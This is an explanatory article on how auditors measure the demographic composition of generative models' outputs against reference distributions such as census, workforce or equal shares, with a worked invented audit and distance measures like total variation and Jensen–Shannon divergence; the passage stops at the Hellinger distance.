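# Measuring demographic drift in the outputs of generative models against a reference distribution

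## What the demographic composition of a model's outputs is

The demographic composition of a generative model's outputs is the share of each demographic group among the people the model portrays. A generative model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text or images and then produces new text or images in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Many prompts ask for a person but give few details. "Write a story about a nurse" specifies an occupation, but the model still has to choose a name and a pronoun, and for a picture of a nurse it has to choose an age and skin colour. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on an image generator, treats filling in missing details as an ordinary part of the task, since a picture cannot leave them vague.

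Businesses and writers use these invented people in design research, product development and creative writing (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *Generating the Modal Worker*). The paper also cites evidence that people who do not see themselves portrayed in an occupation are less likely to picture themselves in it.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked each of six language models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. None of those characters is wrong, because an invented chief executive has no true sex. A single output can be wrong if the prompt specifies the character's sex, for instance when a user asks for a woman and gets a man. Without such a prompt, an auditor can still assess the pattern across outputs, such as all 30 characters being women.

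The *output composition*, written q, is the set of shares a model would produce for given prompts over an unlimited number of samples. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) points out that nothing in principle limits how many samples a generator can produce, so statisticians can treat its outputs as draws from an infinite population. An auditor cannot observe q directly and instead estimates it from the *observed composition*, the shares in a finite sample.

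The words "for given prompts" matter because a figure pooled across prompts can hide large changes in the outputs for individual prompts. When Google compared Imagen 3 with its predecessor on generic requests for people, the masculine share of the images fell only from 67.3% to 62.5%, but the proportion of prompts for which every image fell into a single gender category dropped from 50% to about 15%.

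### Composition, portrayal and performance

Composition is easy to confuse with two other things that researchers study under the name of bias or fairness.

One is portrayal, which is how a model describes members of a group once the group is known. An audit of portrayal typically names the group in the prompt ("a female engineer") and scores the result for tone, stereotypes or toxicity. A model's outputs can match the census exactly in composition and still describe women by their looks. The personas, or invented profiles, that van der Linden and colleagues collected show the reverse mismatch. In three of their four models, the median salary gap between men and women in the same occupation was zero, whereas US statistics put it at $7,592 in men's favour. Yet the same models divided occupations between the sexes far more sharply than the real labour market does, which an audit of salaries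 alone would have missed.

The other is performance, meaning whether the system works equally well for different people. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark usually called HELM, reserves the word "fairness" for gaps in accuracy between social groups, such as speakers of different dialects, and uses "bias" for properties of the generated text not directly linked to accuracy. Teo and colleagues draw a similar distinction for image generators between equal representation, where a generator produces men and women equally often, and equal quality, where it renders both equally well.

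The older fairness criteria for automated decisions do not help much with composition either. They compare how a system treats real people, such as loan applicants, whose group membership comes with the application. Zheng and colleagues examined thirteen of these criteria and found that none determines what share of a set of fictional characters should belong to each group.

### Two senses of drift

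To call a composition skewed, an auditor needs to compare it with a *reference distribution*, p, which is a set of shares taken from a census, a workforce survey, the model's training data or an earlier version of the model. *Drift* is a systematic difference between q and p, one that would remain however many outputs the auditor collected.

"Drift" has two senses. In one, the reference distribution p describes an outside population, and drift is the outputs' distance from p, whether or not anything has changed. Van der Linden and colleagues measured this kind of drift against US labour statistics. Averaging over occupations and models, they found White workers underrepresented by about 31 percentage points and Hispanic workers overrepresented by about 17.

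In the other situation, p is an earlier state of the same model, so drift is how much the model has changed. Google generated 100 images for each of 140 professions and compared the results with those of the previous version. The share of people with the three lightest skin tones on a ten-point scale fell from 71% to 59%, and the share perceived as feminine rose from 30% to 36%. A model can be stable across versions while its outputs remain far from the census, and a large change can bring them closer to it. A report of "drift" is therefore ambiguous unless p is specified.

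Stating which p is used does not justify the choice. For the American chief executives above, Zheng and colleagues list three candidate shares of women: 33.0% among actual chief executives, 49.8% in the resident population and 50.0% under equal shares. People can disagree about which of these, if any, should apply. A reference becomes a *target* once someone adopts it as the standard that outputs ought to meet, and the measurement cannot establish that they ought to meet it.

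### A short history

Most early measurements compared outputs with equal shares, or only checked which sex was favored. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-3 completed sentences of the form "The detective was a", its probabilities leaned male for 83% of 388 occupations. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, introduced the "fairness discrepancy", a distance between the average group labels of generated images and those of a reference set. Their formula accepts any reference, but their gender experiments used one with equal numbers of men and women. The demographic representation score in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* counts gendered or racial words in generated text and, by default, compares the counts with equal shares, though it allows other references. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña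 and Lillo (2025) later included that score in ready-made software, described in *FairLangProc*. The practice of comparing outputs with official statistics came from audits of Google Image Search. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, brought job statistics to language models, but they tested how models resolve ambiguous sentences, not which people the models generate. Van der Linden and colleagues then applied the image-search approach to more than 1.5 million generated personas in 41 occupations. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still defines the ideal as every group appearing equally often.

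### From prompts to a number

Whatever the reference, the measurement has the same five stages: writing a set of prompts, generating outputs, labelling them, counting the labels and comparing the shares with p. Each stage can add error. Survey researchers have long thought about polls this way, using a framework called Total Survey Error. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises the framework as sorting errors by where they arise (coverage, sampling, nonresponse, measurement, processing) and separating systematic bias from variable error. Variable error scatters results in all directions and shrinks as the sample grows. Systematic bias pushes every result the same way, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it and makes the wrong answer look more precise.

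The prompt set determines what q describes, so the main danger at this stage is poor coverage, where the prompts do not resemble the use the auditor cares about. Small differences in wording can matter. Teo and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for the face of "a person", "an individual" and two other near-synonyms, and found markedly different gender shares. Van der Linden and colleagues used one fixed template to keep their models comparable, and accept that their findings are limited to that template.

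Generation adds sampling error, since a finite batch will rarely match q exactly. Batches range from 30 outputs per combination of model, place, role and prompt type in Zheng and colleagues' study to 10,000 per occupation for most of the models that van der Linden and colleagues tested. Van der Linden and colleagues also sent each request in a fresh context so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. In a shared context, a model might follow a man with a woman for balance, and the outputs would no longer be independent draws.

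At the labelling stage, a *labeller* (a person, a classifier or another language model) assigns each output to a group. *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2021) notes that labellers' mistakes alone can keep a perfectly balanced generator from getting a perfect score. Some outputs also end up with no label, because the model refused or the text gives no usable evidence. These *unlabelled outputs* are like people who do not answer a survey. Zheng and colleagues report the labelled fraction separately from the composition, which seems wise because, although the median labelled fraction for any given model and trait was between 80% and 100%, the worst case was about 3%, or one character in 30 outputs.

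The auditor has to decide what to count. A worked example in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* has five male words and two female words in four generated sentences, so 71% of the gendered words are male. But one of the mathematicians in those sentences accounts for both a "his" and a "he". Counting people instead of words gives four males and two females, or 67% male. Overlapping categories can also lead to double counting. US labour statistics let a worker belong to more than one race, so the published shares can add up to more than 100%.

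The comparison can fail if p is out of date or uses categories that do not fit the outputs. Van der Linden and colleagues could not benchmark non-binary people or combinations such as Black women, because their official source had no figures for them. Zheng and colleagues found a usable reference for religion in 11 of the 12 countries and territories they examined, but for race or ethnicity in only five.

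Auditors cannot easily know beforehand which stage will introduce the most error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributed 43.8% of the variation in scores on a set of safety questions to the panel of AI judges and less than 0.5% to the wording of prompts. The Stable Diffusion result would suggest almost the opposite. The two findings do not conflict, because the tasks differ, but neither is much of a guide to a new audit.

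### An invented audit

In this example, whose figures are all invented, an auditor uses a language model to write 200 short profiles of residents of an imaginary country, using prompts that don't specify ethnic group. The country's census recognises five groups, A to E. A labeller assigns each profile to one of them, and for now the auditor assumes that the labels are correct and the profiles are independent of one another. The sample size is realistic, since *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also used 200 outputs per condition to compare a model with a target distribution.

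| Group | Reference share (p) | Count expected in 200 | Count observed | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 120 | 134 | 67% |
| B | 19% | 38 | 30 | 15% |
| C | 13% | 26 | 22 | 11% |
| D | 6% | 12 | 12 | 6% |
| E | 2% | 4 | 2 | 1% |

Group A is 7 percentage points above its census share. Group E is at half its census share, but the gap is small in absolute terms, with two profiles instead of four.

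If the auditor generated more sets of 200 profiles, the share of group A would vary slightly from set to set. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For a single share, it is roughly √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of outputs), which here is √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 200), or about 3.3 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many outputs.

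A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the standard error. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed share, so for group A it runs from about 60.5% to 73.5%. The 95% means that, across many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true share, not that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

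The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no real difference, in this case that q equals p and the counts differ from the census only by chance. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as far from expectation as the one observed. (The name is unrelated to the reference distribution p.) For group A alone, the p-value is about 4%. Many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, a threshold set by convention. A p-value of 4% does not mean there is a 4% chance that q equals p, nor does it indicate whether a gap of 7 points is large enough to matter.

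By that convention, group A barely counts as having drifted. But the auditor singled it out after seeing that it had the largest gap of the five, and with five groups, at least one is more likely to look unusual by chance. Group D matches the census exactly. The group-by-group figures do not settle whether the model as a whole has drifted from the census or whether a model with no drift would produce a table like this fairly often.

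## Choosing the reference distribution

In the earlier example of American chief executives, 77% to 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Even the least skewed model was 44 percentage points above the workforce share (33.0%) and 27 points above both the population share (49.8%) and an equal split. The choice of reference changes only the size of the gap in this example, but it can also change the direction. If 40% of a model's chief executives were women, the model would be above the workforce share and below the other two references, so an auditor could use the same outputs to report that it favours women or that it favours men.

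Zheng and colleagues found reversals of this kind across occupations. They took stories that the same six models had written about Americans in six jobs and compared the characters' gender with both population figures and labour statistics. On average, the characters' gender mix was slightly further from the workforce than from the population, but different jobs gave opposite results. A set of nurses who are all women is close to the real nursing workforce and far from the population, while a set of engineers who are all women is further from the workforce than from the population.

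### The candidates

Equal shares require only a list of categories, which is probably why they are a common default. Using them as a target assumes that every category deserves the same presence, however many people belong to it. Using resident population shares instead assumes that the characters represent the people of some place and that each person counts once.

Using the current holders of an occupation as the reference assumes that the characters represent the people who now do the job. Early audits of image generators used this reference. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) compared two generators with US labour statistics and found that nurse was the only occupation whose share of women matched. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still takes its occupational baselines from US labour statistics.

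The reference distribution can also come from the model's training data or from the outputs of an earlier version. Comparing outputs with the training data can show whether the model exaggerates patterns in that data, and comparing them with an earlier version's outputs shows what has changed. Neither comparison requires a view about what the demographic composition should be, unless someone adopts the old composition as a target.

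The last option is to set no target and describe only how varied the outputs are. OpenAI took this approach in 2025, and the results are discussed below.

Many researchers offer a choice of references without arguing for any of them. For example, *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) presents a training method that moves a model's associations between gender and profession toward a "desired distribution", which the developer can set to either equal or real-world shares.

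### The argument for the resident population

Zheng and colleagues call this gap the missing-target problem. Neither the demographic composition of a model's outputs nor the several references available from official sources determine which reference should be used. Their proposal covers prompts that specify a role and a place but not the person's demographic traits. It builds a target in four steps, then adds two premises that an auditor must accept before calling the outputs' distance from that target unfair.

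They begin by identifying what the model distributes. They suggest that it is the possibility of appearing in a role, such as an engineer in Nigeria, rather than the job itself. Each output contributes one character, and a group's absence across many outputs can matter even if no single output is mistaken. At this stage they also declare a purpose, which is ordinary portrayal of the present-day public. Other purposes, such as simulating a workforce, reconstructing history or writing for a particular audience, might need different target distributions.

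Zheng and colleagues next ask whose presence or absence matters. An auditor has to name a population, say what makes someone a member of it, and defend the claim that its members matter for the declared purpose. Accurate statistics about a population don't show that its members matter for that purpose. Zheng and colleagues accept the residents of the named place because, on their reading, the place identifies the public being represented, while the role only limits what the character does.

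Current jobholders are a suitable reference distribution for generated fiction only if the auditor openly declares that the aim is to match the workforce, and defends that aim. Who holds a job today depends on education, hiring, promotion and discrimination, and one cannot tell from the resulting demographic shares which of these influences belong in fiction.

The reference shares depend on both the population chosen and how its members are weighted. Zheng and colleagues weight every resident equally, arguing that nobody has defended a reason to do otherwise. Each group's target is therefore its share of the population, and this target is the same for every role, whether nurse or chief executive.

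The fourth step is to find numbers. Zheng and colleagues use census and survey figures for residents as a stand-in for the public they have in mind. The match is imperfect. For instance, several of their sources on sexual orientation cover only people above a certain age, while many of the other figures cover everyone. They gave no score where they found no adequate source, so China has no target for race, religion or sexual orientation.

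The result is a target and a distance from it. An auditor who uses this distance to judge fairness assumes that outputs are fairer the closer their demographic composition is to the best-justified target. This assumption is open to doubt, because two models would rank equally if their labelled characters had the same composition, even if one model left most of its characters with no identifiable traits.

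The auditor must also accept that the measured distance is a good approximation to the one that matters. The measurement uses a finite sample in place of the full output composition q, resident statistics in place of the public, and the target that Zheng and colleagues constructed in place of the best defensible one. Generating more outputs improves only the first of these approximations.

### Objections to the geographic reference

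Using residents as the reference looks like the most vulnerable step. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the words "in the United States" do not entail this choice, and they adopt it as a premise. They also concede that borders and migration have shaped who lives in the country, so they cannot prefer residents to the workforce merely because the workforce is a product of history. The choice between the two references depends on the purpose the auditor declares. Someone else could read the same prompt as a request for a typical American chief executive.

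The argument is therefore best understood as a conditional. If the characters are meant to represent the public of a place, and each member of that public counts equally, then population shares are the right reference. This is weaker than a general case for population shares, but an auditor who prefers another reference can see which premise to dispute.

Zheng and colleagues did not audit age, but matching the ages of the whole resident population would have required some of their chief executives to be small children. The obvious fix is to count only adults, because children don't run companies. But if eligibility can narrow the population to adults, a critic can ask why it shouldn't also narrow it to people with the relevant training, and then to people with the relevant experience, when the reference would be close to the workforce. Zheng and colleagues allow a target based on qualified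 or potential jobholders if someone defends it separately, but they do not say how far the narrowing should go.

### The case for the workforce

Matching the workforce's demographics makes most sense when people will use the outputs in place of real workers. A company that tests scheduling software on invented nurses needs them to resemble the nurses who will use the software, and a set with equal numbers of men and women would mislead the company.

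Another, more general argument for comparing outputs with the workforce does not require approving of the workforce as it is. If a model depicts engineers as men more often than real engineers are men, inequality in today's workforce cannot fully explain the result, so something in the model or its data has widened the gap. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) uses labour statistics this way. It warns that the statistics may themselves contain the social bias that diversity programmes try to counter, and for that reason it treats the larger disparities in the images of three generators as alarming. The workforce then serves as an upper limit on inequality in outputs rather than a target.

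A match with the workforce is harder to interpret than a mismatch. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, the only occupation that matched was nursing, which is among the most heavily female, so a generator that simply reproduced the stereotype would also have come close to the workforce figures.

### The case for equal shares

Some prompts have no suitable reference population. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, needed a reference for images of "a person suspected of a crime". They decided against using arrest records as the target because those reflect policing patterns, and used equal shares of six skin types instead.

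Equal shares also make small groups more visible. In the invented audit, group E makes up 2% of the census. Even if a model matched the census perfectly, a user who asked for 20 profiles would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none from group E.

Experiments with viewers give this argument some support. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes four survey experiments in which participants looked at six generated images and then answered questions. In some conditions the images showed only men, and in others half showed women. For all four questions, people who saw the mixed sets gave less biased answers than people who saw no images. The results support using mixed sets rather than uniform ones, but they don't show whether equal shares are better than population shares, because the two are almost identical for sex and the experiments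 did not compare them for groups of very different sizes.

The main objection to equal shares is that they depend on how someone draws the categories. With five groups in the invented audit, each would receive 20%, so group D, which matches the census exactly at 6%, would be 14 points short. If the census office then split group A in two, each of the six groups would receive 16.7%, and the people formerly in group A would receive 33.3% in total, even though the population had not changed. Population shares would be unaffected, because the two parts of group A would still add up to 60%.

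Someone who wants more visibility for a disadvantaged group can ask for that directly, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the request does not identify a target until it specifies which groups gain share, by how much, and which groups lose it. A group's size does not determine whether it should gain, since a national minority may face no disadvantage and a large group may face a great deal.

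### The case for setting no target

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) declines to name a correct balance of gender or race. It mainly reports two measures that need no reference distribution. One is the proportion of prompts that produce more than one gender, race or skin tone across 20 images. The other is entropy, scaled so that 0 means every image falls into one category and 1 means all categories are equally common.

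For prompts describing an individual, 79% of the people GPT-4o generated were male, compared with 86% for the older DALL·E 3. The proportion of prompts that produced more than one gender rose from 35% to 46%, so more than half still produced only one gender in 20 attempts. An auditor can measure this without choosing a target, which is useful when people disagree about the right shares but agree that a model should not give the same answer every time.

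Avoiding a target altogether is difficult, however. OpenAI says it does not expect either extreme of entropy, but it also names higher entropy as a measure of progress. Entropy is highest when every category has an equal share, so a model that moved past the population shares toward equal ones would keep improving on this measure. OpenAI also says it eventually wants to make images more specific to the user's location, which sounds closer to a population reference.

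OpenAI has not continued the practice in its more recent public reporting on images. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) does not evaluate demographic composition. Its tests cover unsafe content and biological and cyber capabilities.

### Prompts set in the past

A fixed historical setting rules out several of these references. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people. According to AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, Gemini had placed people of colour in historical settings where they would not normally have been. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) acknowledged on Google's behalf that some images were inaccurate or offensive. Google had tried to make sure that Gemini showed a wide range of people, but Raghavan wrote that this effort "failed to account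 for cases that should clearly not show a range" (quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*).

For the prompt "the founding fathers", the only sensible reference is the people who held the role. Equal shares would make half of them women, and the resident population would give roughly the same result, whether the auditor used today's census or an estimate for the 1780s. Because the prompt refers to real people, even a single image can be wrong. OpenAI put prompts like this into a separate test in which it expected no variation. GPT-4o's images had the expected traits 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

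Zheng and colleagues can account for prompts about the founding fathers, since they list historical reconstruction among the purposes that could justify using jobholders as the reference. Prompts that don't refer to particular people, such as "a doctor in Victorian London", are harder. The user might want an illustration for a history textbook or a period drama with open casting. For the textbook, the appropriate reference is the medical profession of the time, for which good figures may not exist, while the drama may need no historical reference at all. If an auditor pools prompts like these with present-day ones and applies a single modern reference, some historically accurate images will count as drift.

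### How much the choice changes the results

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, AP-Bench, to put their target into practice. Six models each completed 8,640 writing tasks in English, 51,840 in total. The tasks covered 12 countries and territories, six roles (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner) and two formats (short stories and character sketches), with 30 repetitions of each combination. Half the prompts told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without suggesting any values, while the rest didn't mention demographic traits. The main results use only the prompts with the instruction, because without it the outputs rarely indicated any of these traits except gender.

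The distance measure is Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which here runs from 0 for identical compositions to 1 for compositions with no group in common. The average distance from the population target across race, religion and sexual orientation ranged from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. If the models had matched the target exactly, sampling alone would rarely have produced an average above 0.033.

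These averages need care because they include sexual orientation, which on its own scored between 0.776 and 0.933, depending on the model. At least 94% of people in every reference for that trait are heterosexual, so scores this high mean that heterosexual characters were a small minority of the outputs. The instruction to state a character's orientation may be largely responsible, if it makes models more likely to produce an uncommon one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction can affect the answers and do not claim that models would give the same results without it. Averaging only race and religion gives distances of roughly 0.31 to 0.46, which are still large.

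Replacing the population shares with equal shares, and changing nothing else, lowered the six averages slightly, to between 0.462 and 0.558. The distances for individual combinations of trait, place, role and format changed much more, by 0.279 to 0.355 on average depending on the model, but the increases and decreases partly cancelled out.

Zheng and colleagues also tried tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where the tolerance is the largest distance an auditor would accept. At these tolerances, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the weighted comparisons switched between acceptable and unacceptable when the reference changed. Even a milder change, to a blend of 80% population shares and 20% equal shares, reversed the order of some models.

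Equal shares are an extreme alternative for some traits. In Egypt, they would require as many Buddhists as Muslims. The experiment therefore probably overstates how far two plausible targets would disagree in such cases. Zheng and colleagues present it as a test of sensitivity and do not claim that the two targets are equally justified.

### Who should choose

If people reasonably disagree about the target, one option is to let the user choose it. Nizam and Davis do this for images with a method called target-based prompting. The user can request equal shares for each group, national or global statistics, or custom shares. For statistics, a language model retrieves the figures and reports its sources and a confidence score. If it finds nothing reliable, the system uses equal shares unless the user has specified another fallback. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and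 divides the images among the prompts in the chosen proportions.

Nizam and Davis tested the method on 30 occupations and six other descriptions of people. With equal shares as the target, the share of high-status workers with the second-lightest of six skin types fell from 69% to 27%, and the share with the two darkest types rose from under 2% to 30%. They could not check race-based targets as directly, because official statistics use racial categories and they measured skin tone.

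The advantage is that users and auditors can see the target and argue about it. But the method doesn't restrict which target the user chooses. Skin tones shifted predictably even when Nizam and Davis tried deliberately lopsided targets, and they warn that someone could use the method to exclude a group. An LLM can also retrieve bad statistics. And many users will presumably never choose a target, so whoever sets the default still chooses it in most cases.

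The people portrayed also have an interest in the choice, and they are often not the ones writing the prompt. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes models that predict how a particular community wants images to portray it. For three disability communities, these models agreed with members' ratings significantly better than widely used image metrics did. The approach may not transfer easily to choosing a reference distribution, because it concerns how groups are portrayed more than how often they appear. Several communities can each get the portrayal they prefer, but shares have to add up to 100%, so a larger share for one group means a smaller share for another.

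### An agreed reference still moves

Even when the reference is the resident population, the figures depend on the date and on who counts as a resident. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) examines this using Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset of one million invented adults that NVIDIA released in April 2026. A statistical model assigned the structured attributes, including sex, age and region, and a language model wrote the descriptions, so the study reveals little about which people a language model would generate without assigned attributes. It is still a good test of references, because the dataset stays fixed while the official figures change.

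Song and Hong divided the records by two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces, giving 204 *cells*, or combinations of categories, such as women aged 30 to 39 in Seoul. They compared each cell's share of the dataset with its official share and summarised the differences as a total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Multiplied by 100, the TVD is also the largest gap, in percentage points, between the dataset share and the official share for any subgroup made up of these cells.

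The same dataset had a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.0181 from South Korea's resident register for April 2026 and 0.0056 from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Measured against the register, no subgroup's share could be off by more than 1.81 percentage points, which is about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people. The TVD from the census is comparable to the margin of error of a survey of about 30,000.

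Part of the difference comes from the register's date. Song and Hong repeated the comparison with the register for 19 months between April 2023 and April 2026, and the TVD varied from 0.0075 to 0.0222. It was lowest for January and February 2025. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the register's composition changed by 0.0160, more than twice the dataset's smallest distance from it.

The pattern of errors also changed. People aged 70 and over make up 15.17% of the dataset, close to their 15.20% share in the January 2025 register but below their 16.30% share in the April 2026 register. An auditor who saw only the later comparison might have concluded that the generator underproduced older people, when most of the gap developed as the population aged.

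The measured drift also depends on how the reference defines the population. The register counts Korean nationals at their registered address, including some who live abroad, and leaves out foreign residents. The census counts people where they usually live and publishes totals with and without foreign residents. For late 2024, the dataset's TVD was 0.0056 from the census of nationals, 0.0083 from the register and 0.0142 from the census that included foreign residents. A year later, its TVD from the census of nationals had risen to 0.0139.

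Song and Hong used two benchmarks to judge whether such distances are large. The lower one is the *noise floor*, the distance expected from sampling alone. They estimated it by simulating the drawing of one million records at random from the official figures, which gave an average TVD of 0.0051. The upper benchmark, 0.0520, is the TVD of a population they built with the right overall shares of each sex, age group and province but no relationship among the three, as if every province had the same age structure.

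The dataset's score of 0.0181 lies between the two and is 3.5 times the noise floor, so the dataset's finite size cannot explain the whole gap. Against the 2024 census of nationals, the score is 0.0056, which falls within the range of 0.0045 to 0.0057 that covered 95% of the simulated draws, so the dataset is hard to distinguish from a random sample of that population. This does not show that NVIDIA used the census, because Song and Hong identified only the closest of the references they tried. Choosing the closest reference afterwards also gives the dataset its most favourable score.

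They recommend choosing the reference according to the population the user wants to represent. South Korean pollsters, for example, weight election polls to the resident register, so a pollster would use the register even though the census gives a smaller distance. In the invented audit, the prompts specify residents of the country, so the census is a reasonable choice. The auditor should still record the census date and whether it includes foreign residents.

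### Reweighting the outputs

A user who finds a gap can sometimes correct it by giving records different weights. Song and Hong tested two standard survey methods.

*Poststratification* weights each record by the official share of its cell divided by the dataset's share, so records in a cell with half its official share receive a weight of 2. The weighted cells then match the official figures exactly, so the TVD falls to zero. The method needs official counts for every cell, and it fails if a cell that exists in the population has no records. None of the 204 cells was empty, and the smallest contained 246 records. When Song and Hong divided age into single years, 25 of the resulting 2,754 cells were empty.

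*Raking* requires only the marginal totals, the overall shares for each variable taken separately. The user adjusts the weights to match the totals for sex, then for age group, then for province. Each adjustment can disturb the earlier ones, so the user repeats the cycle until all the totals match.

Raking reduced the dataset's distance from the April 2026 register from 0.0181 to 0.0073. It also made the result less dependent on the register's date, cutting the spread across the 19 months to about a fifth. The weights stayed between 0.913 and 1.093, so no record counted for much more than another.

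The remaining distance comes from combinations of variables that raking does not adjust directly. In an invented example, a population is 30% young men, 20% young women, 20% older men and 30% older women, while a dataset has 25% of each. Every cell is off by five percentage points, but both the population and the dataset are split evenly by sex and by age. Because these marginal totals already match, raking changes nothing, while poststratification would correct all four cells.

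Neither method corrects traits outside the weighting. Matching sex, age and province does not fix errors in education, occupation or marital status, and it does not change the written descriptions. If the invented older women in Seoul have different opinions from real ones, the weights will not remove that difference. The weights also become outdated when the reference does, so Song and Hong advise users to repeat the comparison and the adjustment with current statistics.

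The invented audit has only one variable, ethnic group, so the two methods give the same weights. Each group A profile counts as about 0.9 of a profile, and each group E profile counts as two. The weighted shares then match the census, but group E still consists of the same two profiles. Weighting does not change the model, so a user who asks it for another 200 profiles will receive them unweighted.

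## Measuring the distance between two compositions

A distance measure combines the gaps between an output composition and its reference into one number, and different measures weight the gaps differently. The calculations below use the observed shares from the invented audit in place of q, which tends to overstate the distance when the sample is small.

### Differences and ratios

For a single group, the simplest comparisons are the difference between the two shares, q − p, and their ratio, q ÷ p. The difference runs from −100 to +100 percentage points. The ratio is zero when the group is absent from the outputs and has no upper limit. Group A is 7 points over its census share, with a ratio of 1.12. Group E is 1 point under, with a ratio of 0.5.

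A difference in shares is easy to convert into a number of people, but it doesn't account for the group's size. A ratio accounts for size but doesn't show how few people may be involved, as with group E's two missing profiles.

The choice affects which groups an auditor flags. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, audited the Nemotron-Personas-Korea dataset and used a band of 0.8 to 1.25 for ratios. With that band, an auditor would flag groups B (0.79) and E in the invented audit, but not group A, which has the largest gap.

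Ratios also depend on which group the auditor measures. In the Korean dataset, women make up 29.3% of plant and machine operators, compared with 9.7% in official statistics. The ratio is 3.0 for women and 0.78 for men, although the gap is 19.6 percentage points for both.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance, already used for the Korean dataset, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

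TVD = ½ × Σ |q − p|

Σ means "add over all groups". For the invented audit, the TVD is (7 + 4 + 2 + 0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 7 percentage points, or 0.070. The TVD ranges from 0, for identical compositions, to 1, for compositions with no group in common. Halving prevents double counting, because each extra profile in one group is a missing profile in another. The result is the fraction of outputs that would have to change group to match the reference, which is 14 of the 200 profiles here.

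As with the Korean dataset, the TVD also limits the error in the share of any combination of groups. That error is the sum of the groups' signed differences. Since both sets of shares total 100%, the positive differences add up to the TVD and the negative ones to minus the TVD. The error is therefore largest for a combination that includes every overrepresented group and no underrepresented one. In the audit that is group A alone, at 7 points. Groups A and B together are only 3 points over, because B's shortfall cancels part of A's excess. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) gives this maximum over combinations as an equivalent definition of TVD.

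This limit covers only subgroups that the auditor can build from the cells, so a TVD computed over ethnic groups gives no limit for women in group B. It also applies to absolute error, so a TVD of 0.07 is compatible with the complete absence of a group that makes up 7% of the population. Applying the limit to the share of invented people who answer yes to a survey question requires assuming that the people in each cell answer as their real counterparts would. Song and Hong state this assumption for the Korean dataset but did not test it.

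### Measures that give small groups more weight

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) of the outputs from the reference is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q × ln(q ÷ p)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the outputs, of the logarithm of a group's share of the outputs divided by its share of the reference distribution. It ranges from zero to infinity and is measured in nats with natural logarithms or in bits with base-2 logarithms. In the audit it is 0.013 nats, which means that a profile's group is, on a geometric average, about 1.3% more common in the outputs than in the census.

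The order of q and p matters. KL(q‖p) weights each group by its share of the outputs, so a group missing from the outputs contributes nothing directly. KL(p‖q), the divergence of the reference from the outputs, weights groups by their reference shares and becomes infinite if the outputs lack any group present in the reference. For the audit, KL(p‖q) is 0.014 nats. The sum of the two divergences is the population stability index, a common measure for monitoring change over time.

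Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used KL(q‖p) to test whether switching off parts of a language model reduced its stereotypes about professions. They used equal shares as the reference for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education. When the reference is equal shares, lower KL is equivalent to higher entropy. They report percentage changes in KL, which are easy to misread because KL shrinks faster than the gaps between the output and reference shares. If every gap in the invented audit halved, the TVD would fall by 50% and the KL by 76%.

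The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids infinite values by comparing each composition with the average of the two, m = ½(q + p):

JSD = ½ KL(q‖m) + ½ KL(p‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) ranges from 0 to 1 bit, and swapping q and p does not change it. If someone draws a person from either the outputs or the census, with equal chances, and reveals only the person's ethnic group, the JSD is the average amount of information this gives about the source. One bit would identify the source with certainty. The audit's JSD is about 0.005 bits, so the group gives almost no information, and someone guessing the source from it would be right at most 53.5% of the time. The JSD does not show which groups are overrepresented or underrepresented, and a small value is hard to translate into a number of people.

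The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the shares:

Hellinger = √(½ × Σ (√q − √p)²)

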